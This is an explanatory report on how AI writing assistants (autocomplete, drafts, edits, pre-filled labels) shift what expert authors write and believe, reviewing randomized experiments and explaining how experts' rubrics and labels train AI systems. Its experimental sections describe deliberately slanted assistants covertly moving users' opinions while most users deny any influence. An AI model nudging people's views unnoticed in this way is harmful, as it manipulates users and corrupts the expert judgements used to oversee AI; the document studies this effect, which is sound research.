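# How AI writing suggestions change what expert authors write and conclude

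## Which tools and which kinds of influence are in question?

AI writing assistance is software that proposes, drafts or rewrites text for a writer. Word processors, email programs, medical record systems and data-labelling tools include it, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who draft and refine text with AI in the hundreds of millions. Researchers want to know whether it changes only how a passage reads or also what the author argues, believes and decides. When the author is an expert, such changes can also affect other people, including AI developers, who treat the expert's written judgement as a standard.

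In this invented example, a cardiologist is using ordinary writing software to draft the criteria by which a company will grade an AI system's answers to patients. One question is from a man with chest pain and a numb left arm. She types "The answer tells the patient to" and stops to think. The software suggests "consult a healthcare professional" in grey text ahead of the cursor. She had been about to write that he should call an ambulance, but the suggestion isn't exactly wrong and it reads well, so she presses Tab to accept it. Her criterion now requires less than she intended.

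### Four forms of assistance

The cardiologist saw an inline suggestion, which is text that the software proposes at the cursor while the author is still writing. In Word, according to Microsoft's *Editor text predictions in Word*, the Tab or right-arrow key accepts the words, and Esc or further typing dismisses them. Gmail's version is called Smart Compose. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* describes it as on by default and fitted to the user's own style, and warns that such models can "reflect human cognitive biases". According to Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook*, Microsoft switched the feature off by default in the newer versions of Outlook in July 2025, and in Word and the remaining versions of Outlook in September 2026. Users can turn it back on. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) called inline suggestions the most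 common way AI text enters people's writing. Since Microsoft's change, that probably applies better to email in Gmail than to documents in Word.

With an AI draft, the software writes a complete text first and the author then edits it. Microsoft's *Welcome to Copilot in Word* describes drafts that start from a prompt, an outline, notes or another file. The author can keep, discard or refine them. In April, Google (2026) rebuilt the equivalent feature in Docs, which now composes a formatted first draft from the user's files, emails, chats and the web. In July, Google (2026) extended it to 11 more languages. Clinicians have adopted AI drafts quickly. Epic, a maker of medical record software, offers an assistant that listens to the consultation, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders. Its *Real Results Right Now* reports that more than 85% of Epic's customers use the company's AI in some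 form. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, a ByteDance team had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft each list of grading criteria, and experts then reworked it.

An AI edit starts from text the author has already written. In Word, the author selects a passage and chooses Rewrite. In Docs, the author types an instruction, and nobody else sees the proposed changes until the author approves them. These edits can add content as well as refine the existing text. Microsoft's *Use Writing suggestions to review content in Word* lists additions and organisation alongside tone, and one of Google's sample instructions is "Add evidence to my Research section." AI can also help revise criteria. *iRULER* (2026), a research system, gives users AI feedback on the grading criteria they are writing.

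A pre-filled label is an answer that a model has entered before an annotator, the person who labels the data, opens the item. HumanSignal's *Import pre-annotated data into Label Studio* documents a setting that copies the model's predictions into every new annotation, so the annotator's job becomes correcting them. HumanSignal's *Prompts overview and use cases* lists kinds of prediction besides simple categories, including ratings, free text and choices between two answers. Potato, another labelling tool, can also highlight the likely options without choosing one, according to its *AI-Assisted Annotation Guide*. Clarifai's *AI Assist* describes a button that accepts all suggestions within a chosen probability range at once.

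Authors can reject the AI's text in all of these tools, which protects them from text they dislike, but less from text they find acceptable and would never have written themselves. Before the AI's text appears, the author has thought through a whole passage if the tool is editing, perhaps half a sentence if it suggests text inline, and possibly nothing if it supplies a draft or a pre-filled label. Influence may grow in that order, though an author with firm views may well read a full draft more critically than a short inline suggestion.

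### Five things that can change

"Influence" in this field covers at least five outcomes. AI suggestions can change a text's wording, its topics, or its stance (for, against or neutral on the question it addresses). They can also change the author's attitude, which is the opinion the author reports when asked separately, and the author's verdict, which is the score, label or decision the author hands in.

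Suppose the cardiologist is commenting on an AI answer that recommended antacids for chest pain, which she also has to mark pass or fail. She thinks an AI system should never suggest home treatment for chest pain. An AI edit turns her "don't suggest antacids" into "the response should refrain from recommending antacids", which changes the wording but not the topics. An inline suggestion then mentions the patient's age, and she adds two sentences about older patients. This changes the topics but not the comment's stance, because she is still arguing against home treatment. Next she accepts a clause saying that antacids "may be reasonable in a young patient with no other symptoms". A reader would now call the comment neutral, but she would still tell a colleague that she is as opposed as ever, so the stance has changed and her attitude hasn't. After a month of such comments, she might report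 a milder opinion and still fail this answer. The verdict can also change on its own, if the form arrives with "pass" filled in and she leaves it there.

Each outcome needs its own measurement. Bhat and colleagues sorted participants' sentences into 20 topics and checked which topics had appeared in the suggestions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 500 independent judges rate the opinion in each text, while the writers answered a separate survey about their attitudes. Their assistant was slanted, meaning that the researchers had set it up to favour one side, and both the texts and the survey answers moved toward that side. The texts alone could not have shown whether the writers had changed their minds or had only left a few suggested sentences in.

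Psychologists name two ways a suggestion can influence a judgement, and they are easily confused. One is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a value or answer seen first. For example, a grader who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 may give it 7 after seeing that a model gave it 8, even if the grader reads the essay carefully.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A grader with this bias sees the 8, skims the essay and leaves the score unchanged. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested for this with a simulated medical task. A fictitious AI system recommended how to classify images of tissue, and people followed its recommendations even when the errors were noticeable. An experiment that records only final scores often can't distinguish automation bias from anchoring. The difference matters because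 telling graders to read more carefully should help those who have stopped checking, but may do little for those who check and are anchored.

### What an experiment has to show

An assistant has influenced an author if the author would have written something different without it. Nobody can observe what that would have been, so researchers compare groups. They assign the assistant at random so that, with enough participants, the groups start out similar in opinion, skill and enthusiasm for AI. They have one group write unaided, because writing an essay can itself change the writer's views. They also measure opinions before the writing or separately from it, because a text that contains the AI's sentences is poor evidence of what its author thinks.

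In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, some with an assistant that argued yes, and some with an assistant that argued no. (Bhat and colleagues later found 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions complete enough to analyse: 462 unaided, 423 with the favourable assistant and 406 with the critical one.) If any AI help made people more positive about social media, both aided groups would shift that way. If each group instead moves toward its own assistant's position, the content of the suggestions is the most likely cause. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* adds to this design an initial phase without AI and a third group with a neutral AI, which together separate the effect of an assistant's bias from the effect of having an assistant.

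The timing of the first measurement also matters, because people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to stay consistent, or may guess what the study is about. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes an experiment with 1,097 participants in which researchers collected opinions weeks before the writing task, which should reduce both risks. The researchers could then track how each person's opinion changed, and they found no change in the control group.

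Exposure to AI suggestions matters whether or not the writer accepts them. Writers choose what to accept, and those who accept a great deal probably agreed with the AI to begin with. Suggestions can also influence writers who reject them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that, in the same research, attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text.

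Studies of verdicts can use a tighter design, because a person can judge the same thing before and after seeing an AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy overall, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer in about 33% of the rounds in which the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those in which it agreed. The second figure serves as a baseline, showing how seldom people changed their answers when the AI gave them no reason to. These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The AI's influence could be stronger on an annotator who opens a form with the label already filled in. A changed answer is also not necessarily worse, since the AI may have been right.

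A comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who did not is much weaker evidence, and makers' own figures often come from such comparisons. Epic reports that at Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians had started from the AI's draft. The draft may have helped, but the company describes no random assignment, so there are two other possible explanations. Clinicians may have used the draft mostly for simple results, which raise few questions anyway, or the clinicians who like the tool may be the ones who explain things well.

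Randomized experiments test writing assistants under conditions that differ from ordinary use. Bhat and colleagues' assistant is openly opinionated, unlike commercial tools, and they describe it as an "analytic extreme" that makes the mechanism easier to see. Microsoft Word predicts "words or phrases", while participants in *Reactive Writers* described whole sentences appearing when they paused. Such experiments are good evidence that suggestions can influence writers, but a poor guide to how much influence a particular product has.

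### How human judgements test and train AI systems

AI systems, or programs that grade them, now read much of what experts write. The simplest case is a gold label, a human judgement that a team treats as the correct answer when it tests or trains a model. Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort patient messages into urgent and routine. Staff label 500 messages, the model labels the same 500, and the model's accuracy is the share on which they match. HumanSignal recommends this routine under the name "ground truth". A team labels a subset, revises its instruction to the model until the accuracy is acceptable, and then lets the model label the rest. The test doesn't check the gold labels, so it counts any mistake in them as correct.

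When a question has no single correct answer, developers collect preference feedback, which is a person's judgement of which answer is better or how good one answer is. In the usual interface, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better and by how much, often on a five-point scale. Ordinary users give cruder feedback with a thumbs up or down. Developers commonly reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser and use the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They then use its scores to train the language model. The winning answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong. Lambert also warns that annotators' biases, such as a liking for long answers, pass easily into the finished model.

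Written feedback includes the notes annotators attach to their comparisons and the sample answers experts write for a model to imitate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds gaps in a list of grading criteria by comparing the judgements those criteria lead to with experts' inline comments.

Such a list is a rubric: a set of criteria, often weighted, by which a person or a model grades an answer. The largest are big undertakings. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Chen and colleagues count 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026) each criterion has a text that a grader can judge as pass or fail and an importance label that sets its weight, with 5 points for critical, 3 for major and 1 for minor. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*,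 write the total as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, cₖ one of the criteria, wₖ its weight and s the score on that criterion, which in a pass-or-fail rubric is 1 or 0. Take a rubric with one criterion of each importance. An answer that fails only the major one gets 6 of 9 points, or 67%. If the author had called that criterion critical, the same answer would get 6 of 11, or 55%. Small choices by the author show up directly in the grade.

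The average of these grades is the model's result in a test, while in training each grade is used as a reward. The model produces answers, a grader (often another language model) scores them against the rubric, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The grader has only the criterion's wording, not what its author meant. If the cardiologist's criterion is "consult a healthcare professional", an answer that tells the man with the numb arm to book an appointment for next week can pass, and training will then make similar answers more likely.

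## Can a slanted autocomplete change what people write and believe?

Researchers had evidence that suggestions could slant a text years before large language models reached word processors. In 2018, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 38 people write four restaurant reviews each on their own mobile devices (*Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*). The on-screen keyboard suggested words and short phrases, favouring those typical of five-star reviews for two of the reviews and those typical of one-star reviews for the other two. Paid raters then scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap is about three-quarters of the increase associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating.

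The writers gave each restaurant a star rating before and after writing their review. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars when the suggestions were positive and by 0.10 when they were negative, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The suggestions changed the text, but the experiment was too small to show whether they also changed the writers' opinions.

Arnold and colleagues also found that a keyboard's suggestions can be slanted even when nobody intended it. They trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews at each star level, then compared its phrases with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, where writers tend to pause and plan, raters judged the keyboard's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. One possible reason is that even a one-star review often contains something positive, such as a mention of the friend who recommended the place.

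*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) included a comparison with no suggestions, which the restaurant experiment had lacked. The researchers had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each, and counted the words that the keyboard would not have predicted. Captions had an average of 6.7 such words without suggestions and 5.5 with them, and were also slightly shorter with suggestions. The researchers suspect that people sometimes skip a word when the keyboard suggests the one after it. For example, a writer about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis", tap it, and leave out "green". The experiment found a loss of detail, but it could not test whether suggestions change a writer's stance, because captions like these don't take one.

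### Two assistants with opposite opinions

Jakesch and colleagues built their social media assistant on GPT-3, an early large language model that could write whole sentences of argument. To slant its suggestions, they placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials, the suggestions still tended to follow the participant's view when the participant argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers hid a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the sentences that the participant began and the model finished.

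Participants replied to a mock Reddit post in at least five sentences. About a second and a half after someone stopped typing, a suggestion of two or more sentences appeared letter by letter. Each press of Tab accepted a single word, so nobody could accept a whole paragraph by accident.

Among the 507 people who wrote unaided, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Among the 508 with the favourable assistant, sentences were reported to be 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Among the 491 with the critical assistant, they were reported to be 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds, in which case the change would be smaller than "twice as likely" suggests. Doubling the odds raises a share of 28%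 to about 44%, not 56%.

The researchers also scored every sentence from −1 for "bad" to +1 for "good". Each aided group differed from the unaided one by about 0.29 on this scale (0.25 to 0.33), in opposite directions. To compare results across different scales, psychologists divide such a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The result, called d, was 0.5 here. Jakesch and colleagues call that large, though by the usual convention it is medium.

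The slant appeared from the first sentence. Unaided writers typically opened with a couple of points in favour of social media and ended critically. People with the critical assistant followed the same pattern but were more critical throughout, so the assistant seems to have made their arguments more negative without changing how they were structured.

Judging by the logs, most participants didn't simply accept whatever the model suggested, even though they were paid and doing so would have finished the job sooner. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, wrote about 25% jointly with the model and accepted only 11.5% whole. About one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

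The researchers also sorted participants by how long they took. Among those who finished in under 160 seconds, the aided groups differed from the unaided group by 0.38 on the sentence scale. Among those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, the difference was 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27), or a d of 0.34. Haste therefore accounts for part of the effect, but much of the effect remains without it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers did not assign people to write slowly. Those who took their time may have cared more about the question or already had firmer views. The assistant may also have changed how long people took, in which case the slow writers in the aided groups differed somewhat from those in the unaided group.

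### From the post to the writer's own opinion

The later survey measured attitudes with the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Among people who had written unaided, 35% said yes and 33% said no. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers about as far the other way (d = 0.19).

Attitudes therefore moved less than half as far as the posts did, so judging by the posts alone would overestimate how many people changed their minds. Part of the gap may come from the survey question, which offered few answers and could miss small changes of opinion. But the gap also fits the simpler explanation that people left some sentences in their posts without adopting the opinions in them.

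People in experiments sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. To make this less likely, Jakesch and colleagues separated the main question from the writing task. At the end, they also asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Probably few participants were deliberately trying to please the researchers, though some may have responded to a cue they couldn't describe.

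A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't record participants' opinions beforehand. They feared that people who had just stated a view would stick to it, so they asked afterwards what participants had thought before the discussion. These answers also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Apparently the assistant had slightly changed people's memory of their old opinion, or at least their report of it. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but any result that depends on whether a participant originally agreed with the assistant is approximate.

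### The same arguments as a list

The follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science Advances* and reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, filing their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment. The agreement between the two papers is reassuring, but agreement from an unconnected group would count for more.

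In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided, and another had an autocomplete built on GPT-3.5 that suggested passages of about 24 words in favour of testing. According to PsyPost, a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

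The people with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* explains that 1 meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, while the others didn't move, or that one person in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes. The first is much more plausible after a single short essay, but the average alone doesn't show which happened.

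Whether this half-point shift is larger than the one in 2023 depends on how widely opinions varied. If the standard deviation was 1 point, d is 0.5, and if it was 1.5 points, d is about 0.33. The standard deviation on a five-point scale can't be much above 2, which would require half the participants to answer 1 and the other half 5. Even then d would be a little under 0.25, about what Jakesch and colleagues found. The shift was therefore probably larger than the one in 2023, perhaps because fewer people have a settled view of standardized testing than of social media.

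People who read the same arguments in a list changed their views less than people who saw them as autocomplete suggestions. Someone who has never thought about school tests might sensibly become more favourable after reading a good argument for them, but learning new arguments doesn't explain this difference. The Asia Business Daily, in *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*, quotes Choi Kiyeong, a former professor at Seoul National University, who told the Science and Media Center of Korea that it may be no surprise if AI can influence people, since eloquent speakers persuade us easily. Choi found the gap between live suggestions and static text interesting.

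New information may still explain part of the shift. The list and the autocomplete also differed in several ways. People can skim a list and forget much of it as they write, whereas a suggestion appears when they are looking for something to say and continues their current sentence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the autocomplete works partly by getting people to put its viewpoint into their own essays. The result is consistent with that explanation, but better timing or closer attention could also explain it. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the experiments were not designed to identify one mechanism.

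### People who accepted nothing

Attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. According to PsyPost, they made up roughly 30% of the people with the autocomplete in the first experiment. Counting accepted words can therefore miss some of the influence. A company could see in its logs that a writer dismissed every suggestion and wrongly conclude that the writer's opinions hadn't changed.

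"Accepted nothing" means only that the person never pressed the key to accept a suggestion. Someone can read a suggestion that tests are fairer than personal recommendations, dislike the phrasing, and type the same point in other words. The log then records a rejection, even though the argument is in the essay. Bhat and colleagues went back to the 2023 logs and found that suggestions predicted people's topics even in text they had typed themselves. Some of the people who accepted nothing probably argued for the suggested position in their own words, so the shift among them doesn't necessarily mean that glancing at grey text is enough to change an opinion.

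The people who accepted nothing also selected themselves, and in 2023 people whose views differed from the assistant's accepted less of what it suggested. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing had started out more sceptical of testing than average, and comparing them with the whole unaided group would understate their shift. The comparison could also overstate it, if many of them ignored the suggestions because they already agreed and had plenty to say. Recording opinions in advance would distinguish these two cases.

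### Opinions recorded weeks in advance

The second experiment, mentioned earlier, had such a record because its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before writing. Each wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. This time the autocomplete ran on GPT-4. Science News gives an example from an essay on the death penalty. The participant typed "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

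Participants with the autocomplete moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's side, while the unaided writers' opinions did not change. Without that comparison, a news story in the intervening weeks could have explained the shift. The AI's slant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others, so a general drift to the left or right among participants can't explain the pattern either. Scientific American reports that attitudes moved toward the AI's side on all the topics.

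The choice of topics also partly addresses a limit of the earlier work. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media because people hold mixed views on it and are willing to discuss them, and they doubted whether the result would extend to topics on which opinion is entrenched. The death penalty is such a topic. Still, an average shift on a divisive topic doesn't show that people with firm views changed their minds, because it could come entirely from participants who had answered 2, 3 or 4 in the earlier survey.

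The effect of slanted suggestions may depend on how far the slant is from the writer's own opinion. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), a small study, people reviewed films using a keyboard slanted for or against the film. The suggestions had little effect on writers whose opinion was the complete opposite of the slant, but those nearer the middle were more open to it. One reviewer, who at first thought the film "was not that bad", wrote more and more harshly as the negative suggestions continued, and said afterwards that the review would have been kinder without them. Another rejected "the movie is just boring" and wrote that it "did get boring to watch", which is milder but still a complaint about boredom. These individual cases can't show how common either reaction is.

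### How few people noticed

In the 2023 experiment, more than half of the participants whose views the assistant contradicted still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. Another 30% said they were not, compared with 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's. Participants also considered the assistant knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said that it lacked expertise.

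Fewer still thought it had affected them. About 34% of the people who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Science News reports that in the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied the assistant had influenced them. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

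The survey wording probably makes participants seem less aware of the slant than they were. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two questions, so someone who finds an argument sensible but one-sided has no good way to answer. Each participant also saw suggestions for only one essay. To someone who has begun to argue against the death penalty, more arguments against it would simply seem helpful. The slant would become obvious only to someone who started an essay on the other side and got the same arguments again. Among the film reviewers, those who already agreed with the keyboard's slant did not notice it until the researchers told them.

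An influence of this size is also hard for anyone to report correctly. The survey answers in 2023 differed by ten people in a hundred, so many participants who said the assistant hadn't changed their minds were probably right. The researchers can see a shift in the group averages, but neither they nor the participants can tell who would have answered differently without the assistant.

### Everyday writing and lasting effects

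The people in the 2023 experiment were American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Their average age was about 38, about 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, and about 60% leaned liberal. They earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Nobody they knew would read the post, and it had no consequences for them. People who write under their own names may be more careful about what they accept. But they may also be more tired and rushed, and the posts in the experiment shifted most among the people who wrote fastest.

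All these experiments on opinions used deliberately slanted models, and Jakesch and colleagues expect most products to express less definite opinions. A weaker slant should produce a smaller shift. The restaurant keyboard shows that a slant can also come from the training data without anyone intending it. The opinion experiments also used older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). A current model might write more convincing or more even-handed suggestions, so it isn't clear whether repeating the experiments would produce larger or smaller shifts.

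Participants wrote and gave their opinions in the same session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary and compared it to the ordinary effect of advertising. Later, 1,469 participants completed a debriefing that explained the experiment and linked to arguments on both sides. The 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects, and PsyPost says it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months. Participants in the second experiment answered the same question twice, weeks apart, and a third survey some weeks after the essay would show how much of the shift was left.

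Jakesch and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate the influence of even weakly slanted tools, because in practice millions of people use the same assistant every day and read text it helped others write. With repeated use, small shifts might add up, but they might equally fade between sessions or level off once a writer has seen the assistant's usual arguments a few times. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because each participant wrote only one essay.

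Mor Naaman, an author of both papers, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That number may be right for a close race, but the shift in opinion would also have to last until polling day, reach people who were close to changing their vote, and be strong enough to change how they voted as well as how they answered a survey. The experiments tested none of these conditions. They do support the more modest claim that a single session with a strongly slanted autocomplete measurably shifts its users' average opinion, at least for the next few minutes.

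## How can suggestions influence a writer who feels in control?

Linda Flower and John Hayes argued in 1981 that writers plan, translate their ideas into sentences, and review the result. Writers don't do these things in a fixed order, as *the process of writing* (2026) stresses in a rereading of the 1981 paper. They plan mid-sentence and revise words they haven't yet typed.

*Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) divides the work more finely, into four processes in one writer's head. A "proposer" comes up with an idea, a "translator" puts it into words, a "transcriber" gets the words onto the page and an "evaluator" judges them. Transcription was not in the model until 2001 because Hayes and his colleagues had assumed that adults do it too automatically for it to matter.

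Someone writing about whether social media is good for society might remember that her brother found his job through a former colleague's post, think of a sentence about it, type it and then cut a word. If a complete suggestion appears while she is still looking for an example, it gives her an idea and the wording and saves almost all the typing, so she only has to evaluate it. Older keyboards suggested one to three words at a time, which mostly saved typing. With a full-sentence suggestion, she may also skip deciding what to say.

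Writers already judge their own sentences when they work without an assistant. Hayes reports that people produce more language than they write down because they discard some of it. With an assistant, a writer also judges sentences from the software, often before she has any of her own. The assistant in the social media experiments made suggestions during pauses, when a writer is likely to be thinking about what comes next.

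### One writer's session

Bhat and colleagues studied that moment by having 19 people write the social media post with either the favourable or the critical assistant. Straight afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session, paused it at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write. The researchers used the answers to identify three stages: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalization. They call this pattern reactive writing because the writer judges and extends suggestions instead of first producing ideas.

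One participant, P7, went through all three stages. P7 had planned to write that social media helps people with particular interests find each other, using philosophical debates and hobbies as examples. As P7 began typing, the assistant suggested similar text and P7's attention shifted to it, which is the stage called attention capture. P7 didn't mind this, but others did. P6 said of the same moment, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

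P7 then accepted two rather general sentences, including one about social media connecting people from all over the world. P7 explained that they "didn't contradict what I was going to say" but "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically". Agreement was enough for P7 to include these sentences. That is a low standard, because a writer can agree with a sentence that doesn't make their most important point, or any point they had thought of. P7 did turn down another suggestion that was "fine" in order to put the matter in their own way.

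Some writers lowered their standards further when the suggestions were well written. P1 thought the sentences sounded as if someone had researched the topic, and "kinda started believing in it". After about four sentences, P1 and P2 began pressing Tab without reading each suggestion to the end, a clear example of automation bias.

In the last stage, personalization, P7 found the accepted sentences too generic and added an account, drawn from personal experience, of how and why social media connects people. P7 also deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", unsure that the good outweighs the bad. Bhat and colleagues describe the result as a more qualified claim, but a reader who doesn't know the reason for the edit could easily find "social media is good for society" less qualified than the original. P7's doubt was real, but editing the AI's sentence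 left very little of it in the text.

Other writers made similar edits, such as shortening a suggestion or replacing "however" with "but", and kept its point. Hayes similarly describes first-year college students who, when told to revise, fixed spelling and grammar but ignored problems of organisation. Experienced revisers dealt with both. Eight minutes of instruction in what experienced revisers do greatly improved the students' revisions. The students weren't revising AI suggestions, but if the same holds for AI text, an expert author may be better than a novice at noticing that a sentence makes the wrong point.

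When the interviewer asked whether the AI had influenced the post, P7 didn't think so, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." The AI probably hadn't changed P7's stance, which was favourable from the start, but the subject of the post had changed. P7 had meant to write about people with unusual interests and ended up explaining a general sentence about connecting the world.

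Interviews with 19 recollections can show that the sequence occurs, but not how common it is. Interviews are also poorly suited to studying an influence that people tend not to notice. P7 could report having had another plan, but writers often drop plans, and nobody can check whether P7 would have kept this one without an assistant.

### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

Bhat and colleagues used the logs of the 2023 experiment for evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner, spending 248 to 250 seconds on the post compared with 269 seconds for people writing unaided. Measured by the median, which is less affected by people who accepted nearly everything, writers took 28 of 112 words from the AI and saved about 10% of the time. If they were only using the assistant to get their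 own ideas down faster, they should have finished much sooner.

Writers spent some of the missing time reading suggestions, which were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session. People writing unaided also pause, and the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds. The difference is around 40 seconds, or about a sixth of the session. Aided writers may have spent a little of that pressing Tab, but accepting 28 words doesn't take long. The researchers consider 40 seconds a minimum, because aided writers may also have been reading during pauses in which unaided writers were planning. Time on screen is a rough measure of attention, though, since a writer can look at a suggestion and think about something else.

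The researchers then compared the topics of the suggestions with the topics of the posts. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the posts written with it. The writers typed about half of that text themselves (7.5% of the total). Across all 20 topics and both assistants, each additional percentage point in a topic's share of the suggestions was associated with an additional 0.64 points in its share of the finished posts and 0.24 points in the text that people typed themselves.

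The same pattern appears for individual writers. For each suggestion a writer saw on a topic, their post contained about 4.4 more words on that topic, nearly two of which they had typed themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the post by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in text the writer had typed by 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82). For example, if 20% of writers would have typed something about a topic anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.65 would raise that to about 29%.

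These figures are correlations, and some of the correlation would exist even if the suggestions had no influence. The assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so a person who types a sentence about addiction is likely to see suggestions about addiction. Popular topics will also be common in both columns, because language models learn from what people usually write about social media. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

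Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of cause. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections than the unaided group did, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. However, the posts include suggested text that people accepted, so the comparison is stronger evidence that suggestions change the topics of a post than that they change the topics people write about in their own words.

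Two smaller experiments suggest the same. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) had 200 people introduce themselves with an assistant biased toward suggesting interests, work or hospitality. They concluded that such tools may change what their users talk about. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion, and the researchers measured how closely each text resembled the AI's. The texts written without AI show how much resemblance to expect from the task alone, including from popular topics. Seeing the suggestion increased the overlap in vocabulary only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, a result of borderline statistical significance. The clearest change was in how often a text expressed the same feeling as the AI's about the same aspect of the subject,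 which rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity of overall meaning also rose, but this could be due to chance.

### Rejecting sentences and choosing topics

Suppose a writer would agree with twelve points about social media, six favorable and six unfavorable, but her post has room for five. An assistant can suggest only the unfavorable points without proposing anything she considers false. If she rejects one suggestion because it exaggerates, the next may be another unfavorable point that she accepts. Rejecting individual sentences doesn't bring up the favorable points, which she has to remember on her own while reading about the unfavorable ones.

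P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but the suggestions brought up fake news, mental health and harassment. P15 accepted them because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" Each decision was reasonable, but together they produced a post that P15 had not intended to write. P2 noticed the move away from a neutral position and was comfortable with it, reasoning that it was always possible to take a sentence back.

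Accepting a suggested sentence also affects what comes later, because the sentence becomes part of the text. In Hayes's account, the text written so far helps guide the writer's next idea. The language model also bases its next suggestion on that text. An early sentence about loneliness can therefore lead both the writer and the model to write more about loneliness.

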